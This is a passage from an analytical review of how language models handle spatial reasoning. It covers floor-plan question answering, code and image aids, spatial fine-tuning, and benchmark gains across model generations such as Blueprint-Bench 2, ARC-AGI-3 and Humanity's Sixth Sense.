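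The remaining errors come from the programs. In one example, GPT-4.1 had to find how far a dishwasher could slide, and the correct answer was 1.96 m. Its program returned zero because the dishwasher was already touching a wall or another object, and the program treated contact as a collision. This mistake is easy to make because in Shapely, the library used for the answer key, the standard test for whether two shapes intersect is also true when they only touch.

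The same mistake may explain why code helped with repositioning on the human-authored plans but hurt on the synthetic rooms. The rules for generating synthetic rooms place large appliances exactly against a wall, so shapes often share an edge. Plans flattened from 3D models probably have fewer exact contacts.

In the other example, the program searched for the largest empty rectangle by trying a limited set of positions and angles. It returned a tilted rectangle of 5.57 m² and missed one of 7.57 m² aligned with the walls.

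Free space is the most surprising failure, because the correct program is so short. Once the room and furniture are in Shapely, one line does it:

```python
free = room.area - unary_union(furniture).area
```

For the example room, this gives 24 − 4.42 = 19.58 m². The `unary_union` function takes care of any overlaps.

Rodionov and colleagues conclude that models struggle with algorithms for spatial constraints rather than with numerical precision, and the results support this for GPT-4.1. But mishandling contact is an ordinary programming bug that a programmer would soon find by testing the code on a few rooms. GPT-4.1 had no correct answers to test against, unlike the agents in Anand and colleagues' best system for checking building rules.

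### Code from newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is not a reasoning model, so its programs are a poor guide to what models from late 2026 would write. Rodionov and colleagues tested only one other model with code, GPT-4.1 mini.

Vira and Harris gave three models from late 2025 a Python interpreter and web search. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
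|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | +6.7 | −6.7 | −4.0 |
| Construction | +4.3 | +12.3 | +15.0 |
| Planning | −7.8 | +23.6 | −8.3 |

Tools helped most clearly where a library already contained the method. In one construction task, the model must produce a Delaunay triangulation, which joins points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through a triangle's corners. Tools raised GPT-5.2's score on this task from 16% to 64%, Claude's from 8% to 64% and Gemini's from 4% to 40%. A Python program can compute the triangulation with one function call instead of the many circle tests required by hand.

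Code can also solve planning problems. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro's score at steering a snake through a grid of up to ten dimensions rose from 36% to 96%. The other two models got worse with tools, so having an interpreter did not ensure that a model used it well. The task had only 13 versions and each model tried each version once, but Gemini 3 Pro's gain is too large to dismiss.

Tools also changed how models failed. With tools, the share of GPT-5.2's failures in which it declined the task or returned an empty answer fell from 68% to 44%. More of its failures were answers that made sense in parts but broke a constraint overall.

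These results suggest that newer models would do much better than GPT-4.1 at writing route-finding programs, but they don't establish it for floor plans. Rodionov and colleagues suggest connecting language models to tested functions for unions, clearances, rectangle search and A*. The model would then only have to choose the right function and pass it the right objects, without writing the algorithm itself. Since functions of this kind produced FloorplanQA's answer key, most of the remaining errors would come from misreading the question.

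### A picture beside the coordinates

A drawing could help a model by directly showing which objects are near each other. Rodionov and colleagues tested this on all eight tasks in the 2026 version of their benchmark, adding a 720-by-720-pixel drawing with labelled outlines to the full list of coordinates. The table shows accuracy with and without the drawing.

| Task | GPT-4.1, human-authored | GPT-4.1 mini, human-authored | GPT-4.1, synthetic | GPT-4.1 mini, synthetic |
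|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair distance | 56% → 60.5% | 37% → 51.5% | 95.5% → 99% | 86.5% → 94.5% |
| View angle | 55% → 63.5% | 46% → 54% | 92% → 93.5% | 91.5% → 92.5% |
| Free space | 16% → 21.5% | 15.5% → 26% | 41% → 55% | 24.5% → 26% |
| Valid route | 25% → 22.5% | 15% → 16.5% | 51% → 46% | 46.5% → 44% |
| Repositioning | 47% → 44.5% | 40.5% → 37% | 56.5% → 42% | 70% → 45% |
| Visibility | 46.5% → 36.5% | 52% → 37% | 80% → 61.5% | 88% → 72.5% |

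Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, but distances, angles and free space improved in every column, and visibility got worse by 10 to 18.5 points. Replacing the outlines with furniture icons in the synthetic rooms lowered visibility scores further, to 56.5% for GPT-4.1 and 68% for the mini version.

Oddly, a picture hurt on the question people would most want one for, possibly because the models judged the line by eye instead of calculating. In the example room, the line from the door to the window misses the table by 16 cm, or about 20 pixels in a drawing of this size. Someone with a ruler could see the gap, but a model that only roughly registers positions might not. Nobody has tested this explanation.

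Images reduce performance more when they contain the whole problem. Kaesberg and colleagues found that giving vision-language models an image of the grid reduced the share of puzzles they solved by 73%.

Training on images may still help with spatial problems posed in text. Guo and colleagues compared vision-language models with text-only models from the same families, giving both only text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.1% and Qwen3-8B scored 37.9%. The researchers suggest that models learn about spatial relations from the millions of images in their training data. The advantage almost disappeared when both Qwen models reasoned at length, with scores of 45.7% and 45.0%. The vision-language models may also have had other extra training, so images are not the only possible cause.

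### Training on spatial tasks

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples with correct answers. It changes what the model does and hardly changes its size. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model try a problem several times and makes the better attempts more likely. It suits geometry because a program can score each attempt. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives a typical reward:

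R = w_f R_format + w_t R_task + w_l R_length.

The three terms score the answer's format, correctness and length, and the weights w set how much each one counts. For a route, the task score could be 1 if the path keeps the required clearance and 0 if it doesn't. According to the survey, this kind of training is unstable and needs many attempts.

Developers often combine fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *3D-Layout-R1* (2026), which edits layouts according to written instructions, first fine-tunes a model on worked chains of reasoning and then applies reinforcement learning. *From Pixels to Policies* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a text-only model graphic layout, and reports that the trained model beats larger commercial language models.

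Training a model to do well on one task is easier than improving its spatial reasoning elsewhere. Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can improve spatial reasoning beyond the trained task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples without training it to answer spatial questions. One version learned to draw a grid from a description, another to describe a grid, and a third to do both. All versions then answered questions from text alone, without drawing anything. StepGame, bAbI and SpartQA are older text benchmarks that don't use grids.

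| Training | Huang and colleagues' questions | StepGame | bAbI route task | SpartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 54.9% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Drawing | 82.2% | 64.8% | 34.8% | 69.8% |
| Describing | 73.7% | 48.8% | 28.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 82.7% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 75.5% |

On Huang and colleagues' own questions, training on both tasks brought the 30-billion-parameter model within about 2 points of Qwen3-235B, which scored 84.8% without that training. They conclude that learning to build layouts gives models a spatial understanding that transfers to other tests.

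The first two columns support this, because learning to draw grids helped and learning to describe them slightly hurt. On SpartQA, though, learning to describe grids helped just as much as learning to draw them. Before training, scores on SpartQA and the 2015 bAbI task were also very low for a model of this kind, so some of the gain may come from learning to give short answers in the expected form.

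Fine-tuning can also teach a model to compare pictures. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tested this with pairs of views, made by cutting and pasting between images, in which one object didn't fit. On scenes that were not in the training set, Qwen3-VL-4B found the object 24.7% of the time before training and 69.2% afterwards. The test used the same task as the training, so the gain shows generalisation to new scenes but not to new kinds of question.

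Other results give less reason to expect spatial training to transfer broadly. Guo and colleagues tested five models trained specifically for spatial reasoning. Space-Qwen-3B scored 27.3%, the same as guessing, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 35.5%. The best of the five, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, scored 42.1%. Guo and colleagues say that Qwen3-VL-8B did better, but they use its score with reasoning on, 45.7%. With reasoning off, it scored 42.1%, the same as Cosmos-Reason2-8B. They suggest that spatial training sets are too narrow, or that the models forget other useful skills.

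How a model is trained to reason may also matter. In the step-by-step version of Spatial-Gym, R1 Distill 32B, which was trained to imitate a larger model, solved about half as many puzzles as three models trained directly with reinforcement learning. Kaesberg and colleagues think training method matters more than size within this group, but the models also differ in age and developer.

### *Same Space or Not*

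*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompting, 3D tools and fine-tuning on the same kind of problem. A model sees four views of a rendered room. Three show the same arrangement, and one shows the room after a single change, such as a chair being moved or turned. The model has to pick the odd view and explain its choice.

An object can also be missing from a view even though the scene is unchanged. In one question, two of the four views show no basketball. One shows the spot where the ball should be, so it is the odd one out, while the other doesn't include that spot and is consistent with the rest. Many questions include a misleading but unchanged view like this.

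People chose correctly on 83.3% of the 1,000 questions. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7%, and the other five models scored between 14% and 24%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often chose the misleading views. Human reviewers accepted the explanation in only 34.9% of GPT-6's answers. GPT-6's accuracy depended heavily on the type of change. It found 92% of the swapped objects, 27% of the moved ones and 7% of the rotated ones, compared with 76% of the rotated ones for people.

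Cao and colleagues then tried to help GPT-6 on 100 of the questions:

| Help given | Correct | Correct with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 24% | 12% |
| Advice on comparing views | 40% | 23% |
| The same advice, plus describing the scene first | 37% | 29% |
| A list of the six kinds of change | 44% | 32% |
| Advice and list | 48% | 34% |
| Tools to build a 3D reconstruction | 47% | 34% |
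| Advice and the true camera positions | 61% | 48% |

The researchers picked these questions partly by how GPT-6 had originally answered them, so the gains over 24% are hard to interpret. Comparisons between the new runs are safer. Adding the true camera positions to the advice raised accuracy from 40% to 61%, and from 20% to 70% on moved objects. The 3D tools, which had to work from the images alone, found only 3 of 20 moved objects and 3 of 18 rotated ones. Software can't make up for a poor reconstruction from the model, which is the main difference from working with a floor plan that has exact coordinates.

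Cao and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for the training experiment. They trained it on 700 questions, each in four different orders, and tested it on 201 questions about other rooms.

| Training | All | Rotated | Moved | Swapped | Changed details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 23.9% | 23.5% | 14.3% | 20% |
| Correct answers | 33.3% | 32.8% | 31.4% | 47.6% | 15% |
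| Answers and explanations | 41.8% | 58.2% | 31.4% | 38.1% | 15% |

Accuracy almost doubled, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gain over the untrained model (p < 0.001). The extra net gain from explanations is less certain (p = 0.064), and all of it came from rotated objects. On those objects, the small trained model scored far higher than GPT-6 did on the full set.

This doesn't mean that the small model understands rotation better. Before training, it scored close to chance, which is already better than a model that picks the misleading views. A model that had only learned to reject the misleading view would guess among the other three and score about 33%, the same as the version trained on answers alone. Always choosing the second view would score 29%.

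The order of the pictures affected the results, though it should not have. The model trained with explanations scored 38.9% averaged over four orders, but got only 11.9% of the questions right in every order. The researchers also didn't grade its explanations as they had graded GPT-6's, or test it on other spatial tasks. The training clearly taught the model something that carries over to new rooms, but it is unknown how much of that is spatial reasoning.

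## Gains from one model generation to the next

The argument that size will not close the gap assumes that if accuracy levelled off in the models of 2025, it will stay level in their successors. Many of those successors now exist, and on most spatial tests that cover several generations, newer models score far higher than the ones they replaced. It is much harder to tell how much of the gain comes from size.

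### Why a new release is not a test of size

A clean test of size would change only the parameter count. A new generation usually changes training compute, data and methods, and often size as well. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". As with its earlier models, OpenAI doesn't publish the parameter count, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of size.

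Training can greatly change a model's score even if its size stays the same. Gazak and colleagues fine-tuned open models with about 7 billion parameters, mostly on 1,000 examples, for their test with two sets of dots. This raised the models' average accuracy to that of leading commercial models. The gain was narrow, since training on flat grids didn't help with questions about circular ones. But a developer who added such examples to the next model's training data could report a large improvement without making the model bigger.

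Results across generations can therefore refute the forecast that accuracy will stay flat, but they can't show that extra parameters raised it.

### Floor plans from photographs in 2025

The longest record for floor plans comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, September 2025) gave models about 20 interior photographs of each of 50 apartments and asked for a floor plan showing the rooms and doors. Language models wrote code for a drawing, image generators drew the plan directly, and two agents could look at the photographs and revise their work any number of times.

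A program compared each drawing with the real plan. Half of the score came from the connections between rooms. If A is the set of connections in the drawing and B the set in the real apartment, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A drawing that shows three of the four real connections and one invented one has J = 3/5. The number of doors per room made up another 20% of the score. The remaining 30% came from the overall density of connections, the numbers of rooms and doors, and the direction of the doors.

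For the random baseline, models drew typical apartments without seeing any photographs. A model that only matched this baseline had gained nothing measurable from the photographs. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 beat the baseline, but most of the systems did not.

Some of the low scores came mostly from plans the scoring program couldn't read properly, rather than from poor spatial reasoning. GPT-4o left out the dots that marked each room, and Google's image generator Nano Banana kept drawing furniture. Running models as agents didn't help much. The GPT-5 agent never looked at its finished drawing, and the Claude Opus 4 agent redrew its plans several times but did no better than the baseline.

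### Blueprint-Bench 2

Andon Labs released a second version of the benchmark in May 2026. Every model now works as an agent and keeps a notepad while working through the 50 apartments, so it can apply what it learned from one apartment to the next. The scores are also rescaled so that 0 is the random baseline and 1 is a perfect plan. Because of these changes, 2025 and 2026 scores can't be compared directly, but the new version covers enough model releases to show a trend on its own. In the table, 0 means at or below the baseline.

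| Models | Scores, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 0.271, 0.362, 0.497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.265, 0.544, 0.586 |
| Gemini Flash 3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8 | 0, 0.336, 0.312, 0.386 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 0.245, 0.145, 0.304, 0.512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5, 5.5 | 0.067, 0.249, 0.393 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.5 | 0, 0.330 |
| Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 0, 0, 0.273, 0.332, 0.325 |
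| Kimi K2.6, K3 | 0.039, 0.295 |

In every row of the table, the last score is at least 0.22 higher than the first. GPT-5.5 led the table in May, and nine newer models have since passed it. However, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.10 lower than Opus 4.7, and two other updates in the table lowered scores slightly.

Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record-setting models and finds a gain of 0.04 a month (R² = 0.85). Records can only go up, so the good fit is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. The gains within each row are more convincing because they include the releases that did worse.

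Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.330, compared with 0.304 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 is presumably the larger model, so the difference probably came from something other than parameter count. Size may still matter within a release, since Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 0.330, 0.393 and 0.512, respectively.

Kimi K3 is one of the few recent models with a published size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. If K2.6 had about a trillion parameters, like the original Kimi-K2, total size grew by about one and a half doublings from K2.6 to K3 while the score rose by 0.256, or about 0.17 per doubling. That would be a very large effect if size were the only cause, but Neurohive describes K3 as a step up in both size and reasoning compute, so the 0.17 combines the effects of both.

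### What the tie with people means

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human baseline. This is the best result so far for a language model on any floor-plan test, but for several reasons the matching scores don't necessarily mean equal skill.

The human score is based on 12 apartments and the models' scores on 50. In the 2025 version, Petersson and colleagues compared people and models on the same 12 apartments, and people scored well above every model.

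The scoring method may also have lowered people's scores. In 2025, every human plan had the right connections between rooms, but some had the rooms in the wrong order of size. The program identified rooms by their size rank, so an error in the order also made correct connections count as wrong.

Suppose an apartment has a living room, a bedroom, a kitchen and a bathroom, numbered 1 to 4 from largest to smallest. Doors connect the living room to the bedroom and kitchen, and the bedroom to the bathroom, so the connections are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4. If a plan has all the doors right but makes the kitchen slightly bigger than the bedroom, those two rooms swap numbers and the connections become 1–3, 1–2 and 3–4. Two of the four different connections across the two plans match, so J falls from 1 to 0.5 and the plan loses at least a quarter of its marks before rescaling.

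The 2026 version probably has the same problem. If it didn't, a plan with every connection right would score close to 1, so people who drew as well as those in 2025 should have scored far more than 0.586. Models lose marks for different reasons. Andon Labs found that they usually get the number of rooms right, and that the weaker ones mainly make mistakes about which rooms connect. A person and a model could therefore get the same score even if only the person's plan correctly shows how to get from one room to another.

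The scoring program accepts a rotated or mirrored plan, so a model can swap left and right throughout without losing marks. It also does not measure clearances or check whether a bed would fit in the bedroom. Blueprint-Bench 2 is good evidence that models have become better at working out from photographs how rooms connect, but that is a different skill from computing a route around a sofa.

### Finding mistakes in flat-pack furniture

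In the Furniture Assembly Benchmark, made by the research group Epoch AI, a model sees a photograph of a wrongly assembled piece of IKEA furniture and has to find the mistake by comparing the photograph with the instructions. In November 2025 the best model found 28% of the mistakes. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra found about 80%, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). In Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) also reports that models have become much better at this task.

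The researchers had first tried a test closer to real assembly. They acted as the model's robot and followed its instructions almost to the letter, often with chaotic results (Ethnos, *AI vs IKEA*, 2026). Spotting a mistake is easier to score, but it doesn't test the planning that assembly needs.

The test has only 60 photographs, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, a machine-written news brief. With one attempt at each, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way at 80% and 11 points at 28%, so chance can't explain the rise from 28% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra took a median of about three minutes per answer, which is too slow for someone in the middle of assembling furniture.

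Results on video look much worse. *Flat-Pack Bench* (2026) contains multiple-choice questions about recordings of people assembling furniture, such as which parts fit together or which step came first. The best of about two dozen models answered around 41% correctly and people more than 94%, according to a radio station's summary (101.5 The Fox, *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*). The models included GPT-5, which is a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so the low scores could come from the use of older models as well as from the difficulty of following parts through a video.

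Success on the photographs doesn't carry over to every picture comparison. GPT-6 Astra Pro picked the changed room in only 39.7% of the questions in *Same Space or Not*. Assembly instructions show the correct arrangement clearly, but each of the four views of a room shows a different part of it, so a model has to work out the arrangement before it can spot the change.

### The effect of the test setup

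ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. Many of the games involve moving things around a grid, but the score also depends heavily on discovering the rules, so it doesn't measure spatial reasoning alone.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99% with an alternative one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the higher score as 99.9%. The alternative setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again. With this setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

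The setup caused the difference of about 37 points, since the model and its size were unchanged. Blueprint-Bench 2's notepad could have a similar effect, although Andon Labs gives every model the same one. Comparing scores from different setups can make the gain from one generation to the next look much larger than it is.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, calls the result impressive but asks how robust this ability is. His question also applies to floor plans, because a shorthand that works for a game with a few discrete moves may not work for a room with 152 corner points.

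### Everyday scenes are still hard

Newer models remain far behind people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of what people understand from a scene without much thought. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives results for 522 questions about photographs and video clips. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and people scored 93.1%. The gap was about the same (53.6% to 94.9%) on questions about physical and spatial logic, such as what fits, what is within reach and what someone else can see.

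One question shows a photograph of a long shelf of law books and asks whether two more white ones would fit. They would, in the existing gaps. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got it wrong in all three tries. Any of these models could do the subtraction if given the widths of the gaps and the books as numbers, so the hard part must be estimating those widths from the photograph, or noticing the gaps at all.

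The scores still rose from one release to the next:

| Models, from older to newer | All questions | Physical and spatial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% | 26.3%, 28.6%, 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, 5.5 | 30.5%, 44.6% | 35.0%, 44.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 | 34.5%, 40.8% | 37.1%, 41.1% |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% | 31.6%, 29.7%, 40.9%, 37.5% |

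The overall scores have margins of error of 3 to 4 points, so the small changes mean little. Version numbers are a poor guide to progress here. GPT-6 Sol scored about 1 point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 15 points higher than GPT-6 Sol.

The scoring is also strict. Every answer is open-ended and earns credit only if it meets every point of a written rubric. People faced hard questions too and still got over 90%, so strictness alone doesn't explain the gap. But the scores may understate how much of these scenes a model gets right, as with the lists of objects on a line of sight.

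### A test where newer models barely improved

The best evidence for a lasting plateau comes from Sophon, a test by Gazak and colleagues that uses only coloured dots. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 74.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from 2026, scored 77.2% and 81.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 82.6%. Gazak and colleagues count it among the 2026 flagships, but Google released it in 2025. xAI's Grok-4.20 scored only 49.8% because it kept giving the same answer. Varying the randomness of its output recovered some of the loss, so its score is a poor measure of its ability.

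A gain of less than 7 points over GPT-4o in about two years is small, especially compared with the changes on Blueprint-Bench 2. This is partly because there was less room to improve. People scored 84% to 94% on the dots, and the leading models already matched them at judging whether the two sets were aligned.

The averages also leave out questions that require a number, where GPT-4o had a serious weakness. When asked how far one set of dots had turned, it answered 45 degrees 98% of the time. Its 74.8% average may therefore understate how far it is behind the newer models.

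Sophon also leaves out newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.271 on Blueprint-Bench 2 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.497, so much of the progress on floor plans came after the newest OpenAI model that Gazak and colleagues tested. Sophon is evidence that scores on some visual tasks rose slowly until early 2026, but it can't show whether they have risen since.

### Floor plans as coordinates

None of these tests gives a current score for the hardest floor-plan tasks. *FloorplanQA*'s results all come from 2025 models, and the newer tests don't cover free space, the largest empty rectangle or routes with clearance.

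There are good reasons to expect newer models to do better on FloorplanQA. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its image mazes, and GPT-6 Astra did well on Yin and colleagues' questions about a simulated home when it had a written record. Both tasks use skills that FloorplanQA requires, but neither involves irregular polygons, and the mazes don't test clearance. A newer model could find routes almost perfectly and still make errors in area, such as counting the floor under a rug twice.

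Rerunning FloorplanQA on the same layouts with higher token limits would settle much of this. Learning anything about size would also require two or more models from the same new release with published parameter counts. That comparison is possible with open-weight models but not with the strongest commercial ones.
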